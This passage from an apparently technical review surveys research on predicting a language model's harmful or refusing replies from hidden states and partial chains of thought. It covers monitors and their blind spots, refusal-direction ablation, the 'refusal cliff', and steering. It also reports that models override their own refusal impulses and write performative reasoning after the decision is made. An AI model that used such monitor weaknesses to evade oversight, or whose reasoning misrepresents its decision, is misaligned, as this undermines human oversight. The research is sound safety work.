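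A different judge would produce different probabilities. The judge that supplied the training labels agreed closely with PKU's annotations, but GPT-5 flagged 41% of the replies that PKU labels safe.

### Drift in a dialogue

A polite, sympathetic reply can still encourage self-harm or give dangerous medical advice. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for this kind of harm, tested with Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. At every token it takes the hidden state from one of the later layers, reduces it to 128 numbers, and computes

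gₜ = fₜ − αcₜ + βrₜ

The score f estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. Its training label is 1 if harm starts within a set number of tokens, and 0 otherwise. The score c is high for supportive or cautious replies, so subtracting it prevents emotional language from setting off an alarm by itself. The score r measures how far the state has drifted from the prompt towards an unsafe continuation. To train r, the researchers paired safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt and minimised

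max(0, 1 − r_unsafe + r_safe)

which is zero once the unsafe reply outscores the safe one by at least 1. The monitor smooths g over successive tokens and raises an alarm when the result crosses a threshold.

The monitor has 387 trained parameters and adds 2.3% to generation time. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard with 4 billion parameters that reads the text as it appears, adds 79%. AERIC with Qwen also had a higher AUROC, at 0.714 against 0.683 on a set of conversations and 0.858 against 0.822 on a set of harmful advice. The confidence intervals overlap, though, and these AUROCs use the monitor's score at the end of the reply, so they don't measure early prediction.

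The early-warning test used only harmful requests, with an alarm threshold that flagged at most 10% of safe examples in the calibration data. On HarmBench requests to Qwen, the monitor raised an alarm within the first 8 tokens of the reply in 57.5% of cases and within the first 64 in 64.4%. Alarms counted whether or not the reply turned out to be harmful, so a monitor that only recognised harmful prompts could have produced the same pattern.

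### Risky prompts and harmful replies

That doubt applies to every predictor in this section. Suppose half the prompts in a test have p₀ = 0.95 and the other half have p₀ = 0.05. A predictor that reads only the prompt can be right 95% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.95, but it cannot pick out the few safe replies to a risky prompt.

The variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(p₀) + E[p₀(1 − p₀)]

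where p̄ is the average of p₀ over prompts. Var(p₀) comes from differences between prompts, and E[p₀(1 − p₀)] is the uncertainty that remains once the prompt is fixed. In the example, 0.25 = 0.2025 + 0.0475. Everything that happens during generation accounts for the 0.0475, or 19% of the total, and a predictor can look excellent without explaining any of it.

Within-prompt prediction is a stricter test. It uses many sampled replies to a prompt that produces both harmful and harmless ones, and the predictor scores each reply at the same token position. The AUROC is computed among that prompt's replies alone, then averaged over many such prompts. A predictor that uses only the prompt gives all of its replies the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

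A good predictor may also score 0.5 if the outcome depends on tokens that the model has not yet written. The score should therefore be compared with continuation sampling, which shows how far pₜ has moved by the token at which the prediction is made. In the earlier invented example, the first sentence moves the probability from 0.30 to either 0.90 or 0, so a perfect predictor would score 0.5 at the prompt and 0.98 after that sentence.

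| Method | Reads | Learns to predict | Can separate replies to one prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashok and May | Prompt | What the model did | No |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Prompt | Whether the prompt is harmful | No |
| ForeSight | State after one token | Whether the reply is harmful | Possibly |
| ProbGuard | Prompt and first tokens | Outcome probability | Possibly |
| AERIC | States during the reply | Approaching harm and drift | Possibly |

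None of the main results for these methods comes from a test that compares replies to the same prompt. ProbGuard's target, pₜ, would suit such a test because it can differ between two replies to one prompt, but the reported errors pool all prompts. ProbGuard also reads the prompt, and its accuracy improves little between five and twenty tokens, so much of that accuracy may come from estimating p₀.

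AERIC comes closer in its training, which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt to fit the drift score. Adding that score raised the AUROC by 0.015 on both test sets, but both AUROCs compare replies to different prompts.

Wang, Wei and colleagues held the prompt and the first token fixed and shifted the hidden state away from the direction that their classifier associates with harm. The share of harmful replies fell from 79.3% to 70.0%. A shift in a random direction lowered it to 74.4%, so about half the effect may come from disturbing the state in any direction. In a small study they describe as a sanity check, they also used ForeSight's forecasts to guide resampling.

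A prompt probe can still learn which prompts are likely to have mixed outcomes. *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) trains its probe on a safety-weighted measure of how much a model's sampled responses differ in meaning. A service could use such a score to decide which requests to monitor more closely, but it would need another method to distinguish between replies to the same prompt.

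The steering experiments by Kortukov and colleagues are better evidence that within-prompt prediction is possible, though at a later stage of the output. Their probe ranked candidate sentences that continued the same text, and a probe that only detected risky prompts would have given every candidate the same score.

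## What stopping a reasoning model early reveals

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which takes time and money. Engineers therefore look for early exits, points at which they can end the chain of thought with little loss of accuracy. One way to find them is to cut the reasoning after step k, append the marker that ends the thinking and the first words of an answer, and let the model complete the answer. The result is called a forced answer. Another way is to train a probe to predict the final answer and stop the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence passes a threshold.

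Researchers also use both tools to find when a model settles on an answer. If a model gives the same answer after 50 tokens of reasoning as after 800, the last 750 may have contributed nothing to it. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), Datta, Zhao and colleagues forced three Qwen3 models to answer after every sentence of reasoning. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, changed its forced answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. Simple stopping rules cut about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%.

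The last change in a forced answer can be identified only after the chain ends, though. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, forced answers also switched and switched back within a few sentences about three times per chain.

### What the model would say now and what it will say in the end

A forced answer measures what the model would say if it had to stop, while continuation sampling measures what it will say if it carries on. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) gives an example in which the two disagree. Two chains of thought each have a 50% chance of ending in the correct answer, but if the model had to answer now, it would be right 75% of the time in the first chain and 25% of the time in the second. Continuation sampling gives both chains the same score, even though stopping would raise accuracy in the first and lower it in the second.

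Let aₜ be the probability that a forced answer is correct, and let pₜ here be the probability that the final answer will be correct. The two are equal when the reasoning ends, so

pₜ − aₜ = E[a_end − aₜ | prefix]

The gap is the average remaining change in the forced answer's accuracy. pₜ is a martingale, so it has no predictable trend, but the forced answer's accuracy normally rises while the model works towards a solution.

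Zhou and colleagues produced a large gap between forced and final answers in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model working on mathematics problems. At 90 points where a forced answer was correct, they inserted a remark into the reasoning saying that the model had made an error and that the answer should be a particular wrong one. Only 32.2% of answers forced right after the remark were correct. When the model continued reasoning, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 94.4% without the remark. Someone who looked only at the forced answers would have wrongly concluded that the remark had greatly changed the probability of a correct final answer.

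Without such interference, correct forced answers were quite stable. The researchers drew four continuations from each of 379 points where the forced answer was correct. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the answer at 348 of those points.

Wrong answers can still change after they seem settled. In an experiment from *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, an answer counts as settled once four forced answers in a row agree, which took a median of about 540 tokens. Returning the settled answer gave 39.5% accuracy, and letting the model continue gave about 53%, so at least one settled answer in eight must have changed. Accuracy also depends on how the model is stopped. When it closed its thinking at the same point and wrote out an answer, accuracy was 49.4%, perhaps because it could keep working on the problem as it wrote.

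Forcing an early answer can also make a decision seem to come later than it did. Suppose a model has just written that it needs to multiply 17 by 24. If it multiplies reliably, the final answer of 408 is almost determined, but a forced answer may still be wrong because the model hasn't done the multiplication yet. *Thought Anchors* (2025) forced an answer 100 times at each sentence and found the largest shifts in those answers at sentences that carry out calculations. The paper warns that earlier sentences may already have determined what those calculations would be.

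Comparing accuracy at different lengths can also mislead, because chains on easy problems finish early and drop out of the average. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, forced-answer accuracy rose by 8.5 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens among the chains that kept running. The average across chains still running at each length nevertheless fell by 8.3 points, because losing the easy problems lowered it by 16.8 points. That fall could be mistaken for harm from too much thinking. Even a perfect stopping rule with access to the right answers would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, although it would have saved 39% of the tokens.

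### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning. It used DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, which are much larger than the models in most of this research. The questions all had four options and came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems that take several steps.

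The first method was an attention probe, which takes an average of the hidden states at all tokens so far, with weights learned in training. The second was a forced answer, read from the probabilities of the four answer letters. For the third, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option the reasoning was leading to, or answered "N/A" if the text did not show one.

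On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the text monitor caught up only later. On GPQA, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over the reasoning and took the difference between the probe's rate and the monitor's. A difference near zero means that both improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

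The likely reason is that a large model can recall the answer to an easy question before it writes anything, whereas a hard question needs intermediate results that the model hasn't worked out yet. Results from smaller models fit this explanation, because the same questions are harder for them. Probe accuracy on MMLU, averaged over the whole chain, was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1.

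Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions "performative" because the model keeps writing as if it had not yet decided. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%. Part of the measured gap arises because the monitor was instructed not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to a guess. A reader free to guess could often have predicted the answer to an easy question by assuming the model would get it right.

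The model was sometimes still working out its answer as it reasoned. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were less than half as common per step in those chains as in the rest. A confident probe could also be wrong about the final answer. In a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in one option had reached 90% when the model noted a difference from Python 2 and changed its answer.

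Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. But the paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with "similar accuracy".

The forced answers had a flaw that matters for estimating when a model made its decision. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, they became worse at predicting the final answer during the second half of the reasoning, although the probe did not. This can hardly mean that the models were moving away from their own conclusions. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model cut off in the middle of a calculation may pick an answer that suits the current step. They also did not resample the chains, because they consider the compute required too great at this scale, so the results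 don't show whether a second run on the same question would have ended the same way.

### Answers that a probe can predict before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the last token before the reasoning begins. They used five chat models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, prompted to think step by step, and four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. The probe is the difference between two averages,

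w = μ_yes − μ_no

where μ_yes is the mean hidden state before chains that end in "yes", and μ_no the mean before those that end in "no". It scores a new question by how closely its hidden state points along w. The AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most, it was only 0.69 to 0.88.

The researchers then took 50 correctly answered questions per combination and replaced the reasoning, either with an ellipsis or with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

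| Task | Probe AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.000 | 6% | 78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.778 | 10% | 36% |
| Social norms | 0.998 | 0% | 14% |
| Sports | 0.961 | 10% | 42% |

On the anachronisms task, the probe perfectly separated the model's future answers, and the model hardly needed its reasoning to reach them. Yet misleading reasoning changed most of the answers. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can overturn them.

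To test whether the direction w influences the answer, they added it to the hidden state at every token after the prompt:

h′ = h + αw

Here α sets the strength of the push, and its sign determines whether the push is towards "yes" or "no". Pushing this way changed answers more often than pushes of the same size in an unrelated direction, which changed up to about half of the answers, roughly what random guessing would produce. Some steered models invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated correct premises and then drew the opposite conclusion.

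Because the push continued through the answer, it may have worked partly by making the word "yes" or "no" more likely. It also had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model tested. The probes were weaker on that model for three of the four tasks. Cox and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason do more of their deciding in the chain of thought.

### Decisions to call a tool

Reasoning models show early signals of some decisions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer a request with a tool call, such as a weather lookup. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes' AUROC was above 0.9 for every combination of model and benchmark. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and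 was close to 1 at the end. The probes before and at the end of the reasoning agreed on more than 80% of requests.

Steering used the same recipe as in Cox and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the highest strength, out of 100 requests per cell:

| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
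| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract reports that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the flips did not come from disturbing the model alone. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play music, but when steered, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on the classification of 58 flips towards a tool call on When2Call, and 53 of those involved invented facts or intentions.

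The timing is less certain than the paper's title implies. The researchers applied the push while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so the decision could have flipped at any point. The benchmarks also mix requests that fit an available tool with requests that don't, so a probe could do well by recognising the mismatch. The paper doesn't compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the words of the prompt. Datta and colleagues' forced answers are still consistent with an early decision, since the choice among several tools almost never changed during the reasoning.

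### Forecasts

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that predicts events from news reports. They gave it an empty chain of thought and made it answer at once. On 67% of 302 test questions, the forced answer matched the answer the model gave most often with full reasoning. On two sets of questions from another news source, the answers matched 64% and 56% of the time. The model stated nearly the same confidence with or without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%.

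The spread of the forced answers also showed where reasoning could be skipped. The researchers measured it with the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of candidate answer i. H is 0 if one candidate has all the probability and 0.69 if two share it equally. The model was right on about 56% of the questions in the third with the lowest entropy and 13% in the third with the highest. A classifier based on the entropy and similar measures let the model answer at once when the forced answer was clear. This saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

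Sarfati and colleagues conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins, but this describes a question's most common answer better than it describes any single run. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the share of runs giving the most common answer fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose. If the larger model varies similarly, a forced answer can predict the most common answer even though many individual runs end with a different one, so the outcomes of those runs were not determined at the prompt.

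### A decision that becomes readable only at the end

The clearest contrary result comes from *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), in which Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the words of the conversation. The AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.976 at the end.

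Another version of the model, fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, gave 0.997 at the prompt, so an early decision could be detected when there was one, at least in that version.

Mendi and Bent controlled for more than the tool-call study did. They compared conversations of the same type, so the probe couldn't succeed by telling types apart, and they chose the layer without looking at the test data. These controls may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. The tasks also differ, since deciding whether to interrupt a conversation takes more judgement than deciding whether a tool fits a request, which is often obvious.

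The late jump may still make the decision look later than it was. By the end of the reasoning, the model has often written down what it will do, and the probe may be detecting that text. The halfway measurements could also miss a decision already made, because each probe used the hidden state at a single token. Boppana and colleagues found that single-token probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers only 32% of the time, compared with 88% for attention probes. The experiment used 196 examples, and full-length conversations showed a modest early signal.

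*Why2Speak* also shows that forcing an early answer can change a model's decision by disrupting its usual format. Without any reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from the disrupted format, which pushed the model towards speaking by default. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions back towards the original ones, so the content also had some influence.

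### From answers to harm

None of these experiments measured harmful output. Most of the questions have a correct answer that a capable model will reach by many routes, so its final answer is easy to predict. The closest parallel to these questions is probably a plainly harmful request that the model always refuses. A borderline request like the one about surrogacy has no correct answer that different runs would converge on, so the outcome depends on which reasoning the model happens to sample. The same may be true of a hard question.

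Tool calls are the closest to harm in practice, because an AI agent that deletes files or sends a fraudulent message does so through a tool. A signal before the reasoning starts would give a monitor the longest possible warning. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) similarly uses probes to forecast a reasoning model's final behaviour from its hidden states over the prompt and the chain of thought. However, a probe that detects when a tool fits a request may not help detect when using that tool would be harmful.

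Forcing an early answer is harder to apply to harmful replies than to multiple-choice questions. A letter from A to D takes one token, but a harmful reply may take hundreds, and someone has to judge it as a whole. Cutting off the reasoning can also remove a safeguard. GPT-OSS-20B reviews its safety policies while reasoning, so it may not have checked the request before it is forced to reply. Experiments that cut off reasoning on harmful requests have to distinguish the effect of a skipped safety check from a change in the model's decision.

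Steering is still useful for finding out what influences a decision, but it can't show that the decision was final. Flipping the outcome doesn't show how often it would have varied without steering. For example, suppose a model has a 60% chance of refusing a request. Steering along a direction in its hidden states could move that chance to 5% or 95%, but without steering the model would still comply in 40% of runs.

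## When a reasoning model settles on refusing or complying

By the end of the reasoning, the fifty replies to the surrogacy request had separated into refusals and compliant replies. To see how common this is, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four reasoning models the 1,946 pooled prompts and the 500 borderline ones. For each prompt, a model wrote up to five chains of thought, then five replies from each chain. If the prompt alone determines whether the model complies, all replies to it should have similar compliance scores. If the chain determines this, replies that share a chain should have similar scores even when scores differ between chains. The researchers therefore computed the standard deviation of the scores over all the replies to a prompt and over the replies that share a chain, then averaged the results.

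| Model | Average compliance score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

A prompt whose replies split evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. GPT-OSS-20B would therefore have an average standard deviation of 0.045 if 9% of the prompts split evenly and the rest never varied. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the equivalent share is 42%. So the prompt settles most of GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes, and the chain of thought settles almost all of the rest.

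Part of the drop between the last two columns comes from the smaller groups. If one reply in 25 complies by chance, with no influence from its chain, the standard deviation is 0.20 over the whole prompt but averages only 0.08 within the chains. Smaller groups alone can therefore shrink the figure by a factor of about 2.5, which is more than the halving in the two R1 models. They can't explain GPT-OSS-20B's fifteenfold drop, or why every model had prompts whose replies split about evenly overall but agreed within each chain. If each reply were equally likely to comply or refuse, five groups of five would all be unanimous about once in a million tries.

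### The first sentence

DeepSeek made the two R1 models by distillation, training existing Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples written by its much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled models had no reinforcement learning and no documented safety training of their own. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reasoning about safety policies.

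To find where in the chain of reasoning the outcome settles, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 prompts each for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B whose outcomes varied and were determined by the chain. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the reply ten times. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the standard deviation of the scores of the ten replies fell sharply near the beginning of the chain, in many cases after the first sentence. With GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole chain.

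R1-Distill-Llama-8B generated the two openings about identity theft described earlier, which led to compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B continued from the same openings, its compliance scores averaged 1.00 and 0.13. Both models were trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, so they may have learned the link between these phrasings and the outcomes from that text, but the researchers did not test DeepSeek-R1.

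The published examples cover 28 first sentences for six requests. Twelve mention a user, a query or someone asking, and with R1-Distill-Llama-8B none of these averaged more than 0.11. The other sixteen mostly state the task as if it were the model's own, and they averaged between 0.18 and 0.99. A model that describes a request as someone else's may be more likely to go on to judge it.

These sentences are better evidence than harmful prefills because the model wrote them itself. But ten of the 28 averaged between 0.3 and 0.9, with a wide spread among the fifteen replies, so the rest of the chain still affected the outcome in those cases.

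Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from the models' hidden states. All four models complied more often, but their scores on ordinary reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. The method also worked less reliably than it does on chat models that don't reason. One likely reason is that the reasoning text and the hidden states jointly carry the refusal, as *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

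### Signs of the outcome before the reasoning

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that whether a reasoning model refuses or complies is mostly settled before it starts reasoning. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. A probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The text of that token predicted almost nothing. Within the prompt, the signal for refusal was weak until near the end, then rose sharply.

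For this test they generated one reply per prompt, so the probe may only have learned which prompts tend to draw refusals.

They also cut chains short. For each prompt they sampled eight chains, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and drew eight replies from every cut. If a share q of those replies were refusals, the remaining disagreement was

4q(1 − q)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning.

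This measure begins at 20%, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement was already there at the prompt. The model also seems to have been forced to reply right after each cut, without resuming its reasoning, so these replies may differ from the one that follows the full chain.

In their more informative sentence-level test, three other language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Depending on the reasoning model, 15% to 34% of chains of reasoning swung from one side to the other at least once. The researchers sampled 100 replies from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Before 73% to 77% of swings, the refusal rate was already at most 5% or at least 95%. Only 8% to 29% of swings changed the rate significantly, and those nearly always moved it in the direction the text suggested.

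GPT-OSS-20B had the fewest swings, about one in every three chains, but the largest share that made a difference, about 28% compared with 8% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning therefore seems to influence its replies more than Qwen3-8B's does.

Turning reasoning off left the most common outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning did change the outcome, three of the models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often.

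### Forecasts that improve along the chain

Other studies find that the outcome keeps getting easier to predict throughout the reasoning. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested the two R1 distillations and three s1.1 models in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* Other researchers had made the s1.1 models by training Qwen models on 1,000 science and mathematics problems with worked reasoning. This kind of training weakens a model's earlier safety training, and up to 75% of the replies in their data were unsafe.

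To get labels for unfinished reasoning, they removed sentences from the end of each chain one at a time and made the model reply after every cut. The benchmark's judge labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, so a chain of 40 sentences gave 40 labelled examples. For the probe, they took the last layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence, compressed it to 50 numbers and fitted a logistic regression.

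The table shows F1 scores for s1.1-7B with chains of up to 500 tokens. Here F1 measures how well a method finds the safe replies.

| Method | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the observed rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, a trained text classifier | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| The benchmark's harm classifier, applied to the chain | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
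| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The larger GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students took a smaller test of 60 chains of thought. A probe trained on 100 examples beat them all. Students who had studied the same 100 examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the chain. It is hard to predict from the text whether a model will refuse, because it may call a request illegal and then answer it anyway, or plan an answer and then refuse.

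The probe's lead is less clear for the R1 distillations. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe had the best F1, at 58.0 against 52.4 for the best text classifier. But that classifier had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, at 61.1 against 54.2 for the probe. The evidence that hidden states reveal more than text is therefore stronger for the s1.1 models.

Chan and colleagues then tested how early in the chain of thought a probe could predict the reply that follows the whole chain. F1 rose almost linearly, from about 50 when the probe had seen none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 when it had seen all of it. They conclude that a probe needs about half the chain to predict reliably. The curve has no jump at the halfway point, so that threshold is a judgement about how much accuracy a monitor needs. The starting F1 of 50 is well above the 27 that guessing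 gives, so much of the probe's predictive power comes from the prompt alone.

Probes trained on the reply right after a cut predicted later replies better than probes trained on those later replies. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's stance forms early and persists. The result may also arise because labels for the immediate reply are less noisy, which would make the probe easier to train.

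The paper lists several limits. All the models tested had lost some of their safety training, and none had received new safety training for reasoning. The study covers only refusals of harmful requests. A probe may also predict the outcome without detecting its cause.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* runs a probe at every token of the prompt and the reasoning, which gives a curve of estimated harm over time. In seven models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, forecasts of a harmful reply also improved steadily as the probe read more of the reasoning. Forecasts of a wrong answer to a math problem, however, were nearly as good after 5% of the reasoning as after all of it.

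The comparison between harm and mathematics forecasts depends on how one measures length. Harm forecasts stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens, while mathematics forecasts were still improving at 4,000. The mathematics chains varied sixfold in length, so the same number of tokens covered very different fractions of different chains.

The study also shows how unreliable a reading at a single token can be. A probe that used only the latest token's hidden state changed its estimate by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. A steadier version keeps the largest value so far of each number z in the probe's internal representation:

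z̄ₜ = max(z₁, z₂, …, zₜ)

The AUROC averaged 92.5% with this pooling and 72.0% with the latest token alone. A second classifier that used the shape of the curve helped most on unfamiliar data, where the basic probe did badly. For harm, the most useful feature was where the curve ended.

The test sets contain both harmful and harmless prompts, so much of the 92.5% may again come from telling the two kinds apart. In the harder cases, where the reasoning looks safe but the reply is harmful, the method caught roughly 40% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

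### A drop in the last tokens

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, place the change from refusing to complying at the very end of the reasoning. They trained a probe on 256 examples to tell refusals of harmful requests from ordinary replies to harmless ones, using the last layer's hidden state at the last token. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then ran it at every token while models reasoned about harmful requests, and called its output the refusal score.

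In models that often comply with such requests, including the R1 distillations, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the reply, the fixed template tokens that close the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that refuse more reliably, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, had little or no cliff.

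They traced the cliff to attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They measured each head's contribution by giving the probe only that head's output at the cliff. A few heads pushed strongly away from refusal. Switching off about 3% of the heads lowered the attack success rate below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the cliff smaller and refusals more common, so the content of the reasoning seems to contribute to the cliff.

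For a more practical repair, they scored each of about 40,000 safety training examples by the size of its cliff:

misalignment score = highest refusal score during the reasoning − refusal score at the end

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the 700 examples with the highest cliff scores. On JailbreakBench, attack success fell from 32.0% to 5.0% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 31.2% to 3.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Training on the full set reduced the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%, but lowered the Llama model's score on a general knowledge test by 2 points, compared with 1 point when training on the 700 examples. The main comparison does not include training on 700 randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much selecting by cliff score helped. The researchers say they examined little besides attention heads, and the method needs access to a model's hidden states.

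A high "refusal score" during the reasoning could mean that the model has detected something harmful, whether or not it will refuse, because every refusal in the probe's training data followed a harmful request and every ordinary reply followed a harmless one. In that case, the cliff would be the point where the hidden state starts to reflect the coming reply. Switching off the heads shows that they influence the reply, but it doesn't show that the outcome was undetermined until the cliff.

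In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the same two R1 distillations and a third with 14 billion parameters, and found a drop in the refusal signal at the start of the reasoning. They took refusal directions from ordinary chat models of the same families and measured how strongly the reasoning models' hidden states pointed along them, averaged over all layers. While a reasoning model read a harmful prompt, its signal stayed fairly close to that of its chat counterpart. At the first generated token, it fell further below the chat model's signal. The gap grew by 189% of the average signal for the Llama model, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 20% for the smaller Qwen.

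The vast majority of chains sampled from the two smaller models began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", including chains that ended in refusal. A chat model is usually starting a refusal at that point, so some of the gap may reflect only a different first word. A drop that occurs before both refusal and compliance doesn't indicate which will follow.

Changing the first token of the reasoning has a large effect. Starting the reasoning with the word "Safety" cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and from 49.2% to 20.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Longer safety phrases were often no better.

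### Where the text turns harmful

Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, studied the text of the reasoning instead of hidden states. They collected 1,018 reasoning chains from four open models and labelled each of the 56,931 sentences with one of 16 behaviours. Some behaviours disable a safeguard, such as overriding an impulse to refuse, and some justify helping, such as assuming that the user means well. Others carry out the harmful task, for example by breaking it into steps. Eight people labelled 691 sentences with good agreement (kappa of 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the rest, using theirs as examples.

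In each reasoning chain that carried out part of the harmful task, Kakkar and colleagues found the first sentence that did so and checked the five sentences before it. In 70% of these chains, none of the five expressed a safety concern, disabled a safeguard or justified helping. A sentence that disabled a safeguard or justified helping appeared nearby in about 25% of chains from the 8-billion-parameter R1 distillation and 16% from OpenThinker-7B.

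A monitor that waits for the model to argue itself out of refusing would therefore miss most of these chains. But the warning may be missing partly because the harmful work begins so early. If a chain's second sentence already breaks the task into steps, a warning could only appear in the first. That would fit the R1 distillations, which often take on the task as their own in the first sentence.

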